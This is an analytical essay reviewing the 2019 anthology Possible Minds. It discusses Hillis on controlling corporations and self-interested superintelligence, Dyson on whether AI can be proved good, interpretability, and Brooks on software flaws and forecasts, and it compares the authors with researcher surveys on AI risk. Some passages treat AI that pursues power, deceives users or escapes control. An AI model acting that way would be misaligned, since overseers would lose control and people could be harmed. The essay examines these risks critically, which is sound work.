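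In *Emergences*, a talk that Edge published that September, Hillis (2019) gave a reason why nobody can control such organisations. Ashby's Law, from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, holds that a controller needs at least as many states as the system it controls. Suppose a machine can go wrong in twelve ways and its operator has three possible responses. If the same response never gives the same result for two different faults, each result can cover at most three faults, so there will be at least four possible results. To get the same result every time, the operator would need twelve responses. A company has far more states than any person can match, so Hillis concluded that companies "by definition, are not controllable by individuals".

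His own essay contradicts this. He writes that a controller needs to track only the states that matter to its goals. An inspector who wants to keep mercury out of a river must be able to measure the mercury and shut the factory, but doesn't need to understand the factory's pricing. Ashby's Law therefore rules out complete control of a company, which few people want, but allows control of a few important things.

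### What limits a company

Hillis uses the word "superintelligence" broadly. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* applies Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence, which come from speed, numbers and better thinking. Companies come closest to the second kind, but Bostrom reserved even that term for systems much more powerful than any existing group. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, companies far exceed individuals only at work that many people can do in parallel. Chess is not that kind of work, and in 1999 Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet.

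A company also has limits that a machine would not have. It can make decisions only as fast as people can meet and exchange emails, and it can double its workforce only by hiring and training people, whereas a program can run faster or copy itself. Its employees can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist. A court can take money that its owners want to keep. Above all, it needs living workers and customers.

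Hillis recognises some of this. He says that organisations have to keep people cooperative and that employees sometimes break a rule out of kindness. In his talk he argued that this protection is weakening because companies now put their policies into software, so employees "literally can't solve your problem even if they want to". Tallinn's imagined company, which replaces its staff one by one, would lose that protection completely. The comparison with companies is therefore most useful for identifying safeguards that automation removes.

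Others have used companies as a reason to doubt that AI poses a risk of extinction. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that companies are more capable than individuals and imperfectly aligned with human interests, yet have not destroyed us. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that the American and Chinese governments are a better test because they are much more powerful. Governments have also built nuclear arsenals that could kill billions of people. But we can learn little from either record about a machine that could survive without us, because every company and government so far would have perished along with its people.

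Gopnik asked Hillis after his talk why the present should be a turning point, given that Josiah Wedgwood was already imposing uniform policies on his pottery workers in 1780 and that industry made people healthier in the long run. Lloyd objected that the average person in England had become shorter and died younger between 1730 and 1850. Lloyd was wrong about life expectancy, which rose over the period, though heights did fall for part of it.

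Griffiths gave Gopnik a better answer. Technology companies often say they are only doing what others did before, but more efficiently. Griffiths pointed out that a goal with a hidden flaw may do little harm until people become good at pursuing it, when it may do a great deal. On this view, inefficiency used to limit the harm, and AI removes that limit. Newspapers always competed for attention, for example, but no editor could test every headline on every reader.

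### Whom the machines will serve

Hillis describes four possible futures, in which superintelligent machines serve nation states, corporations, only themselves, or humanity as a whole. He hopes for the last and thinks it plausible, because people have some choice in what they build. He finds self-interested machines the hardest to imagine, and says that one might already exist without our noticing. Nobody could refute that suggestion, so it is of little use. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) had expected thinking machines to be "ambitious, hungry for power", the assumption that Pinker attacks.

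In 2019 Hillis thought the world was heading for machines that serve corporations. He guessed that Google owned the most powerful collection, perhaps followed closely by Amazon, Baidu, Microsoft, Facebook, Apple and IBM. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on his list, so newcomers could still become leaders, but there are still very few leaders. One reason is the cost of training a new large language model, which Brooks (2026) puts at billions of dollars in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He finds the same concentration in driverless taxis, where he thinks only two American services matter, Google's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. General Motors closed a third, Cruise, in December 2024.

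Hillis went too far when he said that the chance to tax corporations had passed. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals, and many have since introduced it. But in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules, which reflects the kind of influence he was worried about.

### Dyson's traffic map

When Dyson visited Google in 2005, one of his hosts told him that the company was scanning books for an AI to read. Dyson had written for years about control without controllers. In *The Third Law*, Dyson (2019) argues that such control is arriving through analog computing.

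A digital computer works in separate steps on whole numbers, while an analog one works with quantities that vary continuously. You can find the middle of a road digitally, by measuring its width and dividing by two to the nearest unit, or in an analog way, by stretching a string across it and folding the string in half. The complexity of a digital computer is in its code, while that of an analog computer, such as a brain, is in how its parts are connected. Dyson accepts that there is no precise boundary between the two. He thinks that large networks of digital computers now behave like analog ones, because the overall flow of bits matters rather than any particular bit.

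His best example is a map that shows traffic in real time. Drivers get the map free in exchange for reporting their speed and position, then use it to choose their routes, so the map begins to direct the traffic it records. Suppose 1,400 cars an hour all take a motorway, where the trip lasts 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars, or 24 minutes. A back street takes 15 minutes plus one for every 50 cars. Drivers who see the map will switch to the street until both routes take 21 minutes, with 1,100 cars on the motorway and 300 on the street. The people who live on the street then have 300 cars an hour passing their houses, although nobody decided to send them there.

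Dyson concludes that such a system contains no controlling model except itself. This is true of individual cars, but people still control the rules. The company that runs the map can program its software to avoid residential streets, a government can require it to, and the residents know whom to sue.

Dyson's use of "analog" also combines two ideas that Hillis separates in his essay. A control system may be structured like the thing it controls, or it may use continuous signals. The traffic map mirrors the roads, but its signals are digital. Today's AI models, which run on ordinary chips, also use digital signals. The distinction matters because engineers can stop a digital system, copy it and run it again exactly as before, which nobody can do with a brain. Dyson, in *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, said of the new analog computers that "nobody's organizing it; it's just happening". But companies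 spent enormous sums to build the most powerful AI systems of 2026 on purpose.

### Can anyone prove that an AI is good?

The law in Dyson's title is that no system simple enough to understand is complicated enough to behave intelligently. He adds that people can still build what they don't understand. He therefore calls provably "good" AI "a myth", and says our relationship with true AI will be "a matter of faith, not proof".

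He states the law without arguing for it, but the first half of his addition has held up well. Engineers built language models that can prove new theorems, and still can't explain in detail how the models do it. The conclusion about proof needs more support, because people can sometimes prove things about the results of a process they don't understand. Brooks mentions a huge computer, simulating a quantum one, that split 549,755,813,701 into the factors 712,321 and 771,781. Anyone can check this answer by multiplying the factors by hand. If a simple program checks every answer this way and discards the wrong ones, its owner can be certain that it will never output a false factorisation, even without understanding how the machine finds the factors.

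Russell could reply to Dyson along similar lines. He agrees that we would have no hope if superintelligent machines were black boxes from outer space. He would instead build them to solve a carefully chosen problem, so the proof would concern the problem, and nobody would have to follow the machine's reasoning. But someone would still have to show that the machine is trying to solve that problem and not a slightly different one. This might be possible for a program that engineers write line by line, but for a network that learned its behaviour in training, it requires looking inside, where Dyson's law applies. We also can't check whether a machine is being good to people the way we can check a factorization by multiplying the factors.

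Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and four colleagues explained how a small network had learned to add numbers on a circular scale, as on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It treated the numbers as angles and combined them using trigonometry, a method nobody had taught it. This result doesn't contradict Dyson's law, because addition is hardly intelligence. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in one of its large models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

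A system can therefore be partly understandable even when it is too complicated to understand completely, which Dyson's law leaves out. Partial understanding may be enough to catch some faults, much as a doctor can find a tumour without a theory of the brain. It is not enough to prove that a large model will never deceive its users, and nobody has produced such a proof. Dyson is right about AI today, but he gives no good reason why it must stay that way.

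### Brooks and the ninth slot

Brooks does not share the fear of superintelligence. Russell quotes him as saying that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the trouble it was causing, which is close to Pinker's view. His essay "The Inhuman Mess Our Machines Have Gotten Us Into" blames insecure software and companies that profit from tracking people, both more ordinary developments.

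The insecurity comes partly from a design that John von Neumann described in 1945, in which a computer keeps its instructions and data in the same memory. Brooks's example is the buffer overrun. In a simplified case, memory is a row of numbered slots. A program sets aside slots 1 to 8 for a user's name, and slot 9 tells the computer where to find its next instruction. The programmer assumed no name would be longer than eight characters, so the program copies whatever the user types without counting. An attacker types eight characters that are really instructions, followed by a ninth that means "go to slot 1". The computer then runs the attacker's instructions as if they were part of the program.

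The program could prevent this by counting the characters first, and many modern programming languages do so automatically. Brooks thinks such mistakes are common because computers improved so fast that programmers rushed to keep up and abandoned the care usual in other kinds of engineering. He did not expect a quick fix, although power grids, banks and voting systems all depend on this software. There has been some progress. In his 2026 scorecard, Brooks describes trying to adapt an old program of his to Apple's newer chips and finding that Apple had deliberately blocked his usual way of turning data into instructions. When he asked ChatGPT for help, it gave him commands that did not exist.

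### More than 100,000 flaws

The public catalogue of software flaws gives each one a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU counted 97,664, already more than twice its figure of 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI was behind "a majority of what we're seeing". Anthropic has a large programme for finding flaws, but only 442 came from it, so most of the increase must come from many other people using similar tools.

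Most of these flaws already existed, so the increase doesn't mean that software became twice as bad in a year. A flaw also has to be found before anyone can repair it. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that AI was helping researchers more than attackers. VulnCheck says that the share of all flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent. But because the number of flaws has doubled, the same share means twice as many attacks to defend against.

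Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the group counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is a yearly rate about two-thirds higher. Google's total is roughly a tenth of what VulnCheck's percentage implies, so the two must define exploitation differently, but both point to an increase.

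The group's researchers suspect that attackers use AI mainly on flaws that already have a repair. When a company publishes a repair, an attacker can compare the old and new versions, see what changed and attack everyone who has not yet installed it. Few organisations can install every repair at once, and Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises them to start with flaws that attackers are using, on important systems that outsiders can reach.

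Brooks was right about the mess in software. It matters more to the debate about superintelligence than he suggests, because it weakens Pinker's reassurance that an AI would need people's cooperation.

### What the browser remembers

Brooks's complaint about tracking begins with a change in how programs work. Early computer scientists thought of a program as something that computes an answer to a question and then stops, but a web browser keeps running. It can record which pages a user requests, find connections between them, and send the results to the company that made it. Companies can combine these with the user's purchases, social media posts and phone locations. Users agree to this in contracts they don't read, and Brooks thinks they would never give up the same rights to another person face to face. Some governments use similar methods to suppress dissent.

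Personal AI agents have since made this problem larger, because a user who connects one to an email account may reveal more in a day than a browser could infer in a year. Brooks calls for engineering, laws and above all moral leadership. The appeal to leadership is the weakest part of his answer. Hillis's oil company already has leaders who care, but it lacks a reason to act on their values when doing so costs money, and laws can supply that reason.

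### Brooks marks his own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of predictions, with dates, about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to score them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. In his January 2026 scorecard he judged that they had "held up pretty well", but that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

Brooks's latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, dates from the second half of 2026. In it he judges seven more predictions before their deadlines and counts six of them as right. For example, he had said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he expects Waymo to reach only ten cities by the end of 2026. He had also said that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. He was wrong about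 space tourism, where he had expected flights more than once a week by 2026. Nineteen predictions remain open, and five of those are about things he doesn't expect before 2050.

This is a more honest record than most forecasters keep, but it makes his forecasting look better than it is. Most of his predictions give the earliest date at which something might happen, so they also come true if it never happens, and someone who doubted everything would score well. Predictions with a deadline are harder to get right, and he did worse on them. He expected conversational agents with a long memory to be in use by 2025, and says that this was too optimistic.

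His best-known success is also debatable. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work already published. In his scorecard he counts large language models as that next big thing, and they fit the dates. But he also explains there that these models are built on the same kind of network with many more layers, so he was right about when the excitement would come but wrong that it would come from something beyond deep learning.

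Brooks has added five predictions for the years to 2036. He expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human ones, and walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to stand near unless engineers invent new mechanisms. He has a commercial interest in these predictions, since his company makes warehouse robots that compete for the same work. He also predicts that progress in language models will come from constraining them, because a model by itself produces something that only sounds like an answer. The mathematical proofs of 2026 partly support him, because a proof checker is one such constraint. The models still had to find the correct proofs, however, since a checker can only reject bad ones.

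## How far the book represents scientific opinion in 2019

Whether the essays reflect what scientists believed in 2019 depends on how Brockman chose the authors and on what AI researchers said in much larger surveys. The book's blurb describes the authors as people who have thought about AI "for most of their careers". This is true of Russell, Pearl and Dennett, but hardly of a geneticist like Church or a curator like Obrist. Brooks is unusual among them because he has built robots for most of his life and once directed MIT's AI laboratory.

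### Twenty-five people as a sample

Only five of the authors made their careers in computer science or robotics. Griffiths, Pentland and Tegmark have also published research on machine learning, so about eight of the authors are AI researchers. There are as many physicists as computer scientists. A physicist is qualified to judge whether the laws of nature allow a thinking machine, as Wilczek and Tegmark do, but has no special knowledge of how soon anyone will build one.

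Nearly half the authors also worked at universities a few miles apart. Brockman's page for the book lists eight at MIT (Lloyd, Brooks, Wilczek, Tegmark, Kaiser, Gershenfeld, Pentland and Jones). Three more taught at Harvard, and Dennett taught at Tufts. Four authors worked in Europe and none in Asia, where much of the world's AI research took place.

Only three of the twenty-five contributors, Dragan, Gopnik and Jones, are women. AI research was no more balanced. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that 91 per cent of the researchers who answered its 2019 survey were men.

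A less obvious bias is toward people who write books. Brockman's page lists at least one book for twenty-three contributors, all except Tallinn and Dragan. Machine-learning researchers mostly publish short conference papers, and few need a literary agent.

### Who is missing

The largest gap is in deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio did more than anyone to develop it, and in March 2019, a month after the book came out, they won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. None of them wrote for the book, and neither did anyone on the staff of DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain or Facebook's AI laboratory, although Demis Hassabis of DeepMind came to the meetings. The book therefore includes Pearl's and Gopnik's criticisms of deep learning but no reply from the people who developed it.

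Brockman also left out Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two best-known writers on the danger of superintelligence, so the omissions don't all favour one side. In 2019 the deep-learning pioneers Hinton, Bengio and LeCun would probably have made the book more confident about deep learning, but not more worried. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. He and Bengio signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI that year, but LeCun still thinks such fears are exaggerated.

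### The agent and his donor

Kirkus Reviews noted that Brockman was one of the leading literary agents for science, so the thinkers he approached were "not inclined to refuse". This helped him assemble a remarkable group of contributors, but they were people he already knew or wanted to know. They had also met to discuss the subject, so their essays are not twenty-five independent opinions. An editor who wants a lively book also has reason to choose people who disagree strongly, so moderate views may be rarer in the book than among researchers.

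Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender from 2008, was by far the largest donor to the Edge Foundation, which ran Brockman's salon, Edge. In September 2019 BuzzFeed News reported, from tax filings, that Epstein's charities had given about $638,000 of the roughly $857,000 the foundation received in donations between 2001 and 2017. These figures are not evidence that he paid for this book or influenced the choice of authors.

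An author's presence in the book, or in the files the House committee released, implies nothing about that author. Epstein's papers include a draft of the whole book, so every contributor's name appears in them.

### What researchers said in 2016 and 2019

Surveys of AI researchers give a wider view. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in the spring of 2016 to all 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the previous year's two main machine-learning conferences, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at the same two conferences in the autumn of 2019, seven months after Penguin published *Possible Minds*, so theirs is the best survey to compare with the book. They asked about a slightly easier target,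 in which machines together do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in the autumn of 2023. The survey used the 2016 definition again and added four more conferences and journals.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
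| Replies | 352 | 524 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Even chance of human-level AI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 2% | 5% |

All three teams gave human extinction as their example of an extremely bad outcome. The table shows total replies, but many people answered only some of the questions. The 2019 date, for instance, is based on answers from 289 people.

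By this measure, the book's authors expected human-level AI a little early. Rich Lord of the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, whom Mind Matters quotes, found that several of them thought it was two to four decades away (2039 to 2059). Tegmark's date of 2040–50 seems to come from an older survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. They asked only when a machine could do most human professions as well as a typical person, so respondents had reason to expect it sooner. If Tegmark had used the 2016 survey, his date would have been 2061.

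The researchers surveyed in 2019 may even have become more cautious, since they gave almost the same date as the 2016 group for an easier target. Zhang and colleagues also went back to the people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 of them with their earlier replies. The date for this group had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the shift could be due to chance.

Tallinn saw far more danger than the typical researcher surveyed in 2019, who put the chance of any extremely bad outcome at 2 per cent and of an extremely good one at 20 per cent. Tallinn wrote that a runaway process will "likely" kill everyone. Pinker's view was much closer to the typical one. But few people would call the danger preposterous if an aircraft had a 2 per cent chance of crashing.

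The absence of authors from Asia may also have affected the book's forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected it in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The gap appeared again in 2019, and in 2023 the difference between Asia and the rest of the world was still eleven years.

### Russell's argument goes to a vote

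Russell had published an early version of his argument on Edge in 2014, and Grace's team asked researchers about an excerpt from it in 2016. Eleven per cent said it did not identify a real problem, 19 per cent called the problem unimportant, 31 per cent moderately important, 34 per cent important and 5 per cent one of the most important in the field. The last two groups total 39 per cent, which is evidently the source of Tallinn's statement that 40 per cent of experts think there is a bomb on the plane.

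Tallinn did not mention the survey's next question, which asked how valuable it was to work on Russell's problem at the time. Of the respondents, 63 per cent said it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8 per cent said it was more valuable. Most researchers thus held something like Andrew Ng's position, that the worry was reasonable but early.

By 2023 Russell had gained a good deal of support. The share of researchers who thought his problem very important, or among the most important, had risen to 54 per cent. The share who thought it harder than other problems had risen from 33 to 57 per cent, and 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 48. Researchers still did not generally think his problem more valuable to work on than other problems.

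### Who answers, and what the wording does

About four in five of the researchers did not reply, and those who did may differ from the rest. Such differences can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of the 2023 extinction question from people who had chosen to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was around 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the AI researchers. The wording and the date also differed, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

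As a precaution in 2016, Grace's team left the subject out of the invitation and kept the survey to twelve minutes. The team found that respondents were similar to a sample of non-respondents in country and experience but had fewer citations, averaging 2,741 against 4,528. Respondents in 2019 also tended to be less prominent. Half of the 2016 respondents had worked in the field for six years or less. The surveys therefore lean towards young and little-known researchers, whereas Brockman's contributors were nearly all famous and most had worked for decades.

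The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, half of the researchers named the year by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50 per cent, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 50 years. Both questions were about the same belief, but the first put the 50 per cent point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The date also moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about machines taking over every occupation instead of every task. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the second gap, since a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job.

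The calculations also cannot represent the answer "never". Each team fitted a curve to every person's replies, and that curve eventually climbs to 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues point out that some researchers may believe human-level AI will never exist, and the method counts them as expecting it very late.

### How the forecasts moved, and how they did

The date by which researchers expected human-level AI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in the following year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. If their forecasts had been well founded, one year of news, however dramatic, should not have changed them so much.

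Some of their predictions can now be checked. In 2016 they gave an even chance that a program would beat professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033. The 2019 group said 2024, and DeepMind announced such a program in March 2020, about six months after that group answered. But researchers sometimes expected progress too soon. The 2016 group expected about four of their milestones to be reached by January 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted two.

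Researchers' largest errors were to overestimate progress in robotics and underestimate it in mathematics. In 2016, they expected that in about six years a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant. A robot that could fold a towel was still news in December 2026. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that within 27 years AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem of the sort that carries a million-dollar prize. Three years later, AI settled the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was just as famous among topologists. Lloyd and Brooks, who were sceptical about robots, judged the future of robotics better than the average machine-learning researcher did.

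### Where the essays fit in 2023

The 2023 survey asked researchers about eleven possible harms from AI, including many that worried the essayists. Dennett's worry, the spread of false information (for example through deepfakes), ranked first, and 86 per cent of researchers said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Seventy-three per cent said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people, so Pinker's calm about surveillance was a minority view.

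Pinker's view of machines' motives had more support. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have in 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the typical researcher thought less likely than not. But 82 per cent thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is the behaviour Russell fears. Only one in five thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices, a result Dyson and Pearl would have expected.

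Tallinn's view was still far from that of most researchers. Only one researcher in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 25 per cent or more. Yet 58 per cent gave it at least 5 per cent, including nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median estimate of the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of power, was 5 per cent, but it was 10 per cent when the question mentioned people's inability to control AI. This is odd, because extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction through AI in general. The wording may have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked.

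### The newest surveys

Twelve minutes is a short time to consider the future of humanity. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of experts who answer new questions every few weeks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers.

Even so, one of its best-known results was easy to misread. The experts predicted what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to the world of 2030. The average expert's answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. An expert who saw a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that everyone would recognise it would give that answer, but so would one who was sure that progress would be middling and that 23 per cent of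 the panel would call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers complained, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that a November 2026 survey of AI researchers found more than half in favour of slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Three years earlier, Grace's team had asked what speed of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent wanted it slower and 38 per cent wanted it faster. Preferring a slower pace is not quite the same as favouring a slowdown, so the two figures can't measure the change exactly. But slowing or stopping development now has wide support in the field, whereas it would have looked eccentric in the 2019 book, where even Tegmark and Tallinn didn't ask for a halt.

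### Two other collections

Brockman had asked a similar question in 2015, when Edge's annual question was what people thought about machines that think. Well over a hundred people replied. On Perlego, the publisher's description of the resulting book, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, begins with Stephen Hawking's fear that AI "could spell the end of the human race" and contrasts it with the views of people who look forward to superintelligence. The marketing for *Possible Minds* used the same contrast four years later.

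At least a dozen of the 2019 contributors had also written for the earlier book in 2015, among them Russell, Pinker, Dennett, Tegmark, Brooks and Gopnik. Gopnik asked in her title whether machines could ever be as smart as three-year-olds. The 2015 book covered more ground because it also had room for Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, but its replies ran to only a page or two, too short to set out an argument and deal with objections.

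For *Architects of Intelligence*, published in November 2018, the futurist Martin Ford interviewed twenty-three people, nearly all of whom worked on AI, and asked them many of the same questions. Six were women, and the group included Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis, Ng and Bostrom, none of whom are in Brockman's book. Brooks, Pearl and Russell are in both. Ford's book is the better guide to what leading AI researchers thought at the time, but Brockman's is better on questions they seldom ask, such as what a company has in common with a machine.

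Ford also asked for the year by which AGI would have at least an even chance of existing. Eighteen people answered, sixteen of them anonymously. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and Brooks said 2200. The average was 2099, and the median, which extreme answers affect less, was also in the 2090s. The leaders of the field expected AGI about thirty years later than ordinary researchers did in the surveys. This weakens the suspicion that Brockman's authors dismissed the new AI because they were too far removed from the work, since people much closer to it also thought AGI was a long way off.

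### What the reviewers made of it

The book is less unified than Publishers Weekly suggested in October 2018, when it wrote that the authors disagree on the answers but agree that the major question is what dangers AI might present. Kaiser writes about the meaning of information, Gopnik about how children learn and Obrist about artists, and danger is not the main subject of any of these essays.

Kirkus Reviews called the question of whether AI will be good or disastrous nearly "a dead horse", though it recommended the book as an introduction. It also repeated a common mistake about Wiener, saying that he warned of powerful men who would use machines to oppress others but failed to foresee that people would come to fear the machines themselves. Wiener had expressed that fear in his story of the genie.

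Kenneth Cukier's review in *Foreign Affairs* was one of the warmest. He called the book "a fascinating map" but said it lacked any serious discussion of the drawbacks of safety and openness. Many of the contributors praise AI that people can understand, but the systems that work best are often the hardest to explain. Cukier imagined a program that raises the accuracy of a test for a fatal disease from 90 to 91 per cent, although nobody can say how. Refusing to use it would mean one more wrong diagnosis for every hundred patients. He said the book also neglects the drawbacks of privacy rules, which may make a medical system less effective by keeping personal data out of it. Brooks writes at length about what companies take from their users but doesn't consider how patients might benefit.

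In "AI minds need to think about energy constraints", published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė objected to a different omission. Church was the only contributor to address energy, comparing Watson's consumption with the human brain's. Her objection looks stronger now that electricity has become one of the main limits on how many data centres companies can build.

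Selinger wrote the harshest review, in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. He thought Brockman had chosen the contributors because their honours made them household names, or nearly so, and wished he had looked for people who study political economy. He singled out Tallinn, who calls the debate about unemployment and biased algorithms "stunningly parochial". Tallinn also writes that big corporations are nonhuman machines with their own interests, but he doesn't ask how anyone might limit their power. Selinger found Pinker's faith in rational argument just as naive, and objected to giving the last chapter to Wolfram, who expects people to go along with whatever AIs suggest.

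Selinger prefers the argument of the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. Elon Musk had imagined an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang replied that technology companies already behave this way, and that their founders fear a ruthless machine because they see themselves in it. This might explain why the story appeals to Musk. It explains less about Russell, a professor who has never run a large technology company, and it doesn't affect whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous. Selinger is right that nobody in the book offers a detailed plan for controlling companies. But he leaves out the contributor who best supports his case, Hillis, whose entire essay is about corporations that have escaped control.

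Mind Matters, a site that defends the view that human minds are exceptional, asked why nobody in the book considered that thinking machines might be impossible. That is a fair question about Brockman's selection, even for readers who find the arguments for impossibility weak. Every contributor who discusses the matter assumes that a brain is a physical system that machines could in principle match, and Brockman invited nobody to dispute this.

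Kelsey Piper reviewed the book together with Ford's for *Vox*. In the extract that Edge reprinted as *How will AI change our lives?* (2019), she writes that the essays left her "intrigued, fascinated, and alarmed in turn". She was alarmed that experts' dates for general AI ranged from 20 years to two centuries away, and that they could not agree even on basic definitions. She wrote that they were at best the blind men with their elephant, as Brockman had presented them, and at worst walking into "a deadly mistake", because none of them treated their colleagues' different expectations as a warning sign.

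Piper's argument applies to Tallinn as much as to Pinker, whichever of them is right. If capable people who have studied a question give answers that far apart, most of them must be wrong, and each has a reason to be less sure. But the essays probably make the experts look more certain than they were. When Grace's team asked researchers to divide 100 per cent among the possible outcomes, 64 per cent of them gave some chance to both an extremely good future and an extremely bad one. An essayist with eleven pages has to argue for something, and few people can do that while giving the opposing view a 20 per cent chance of being right.
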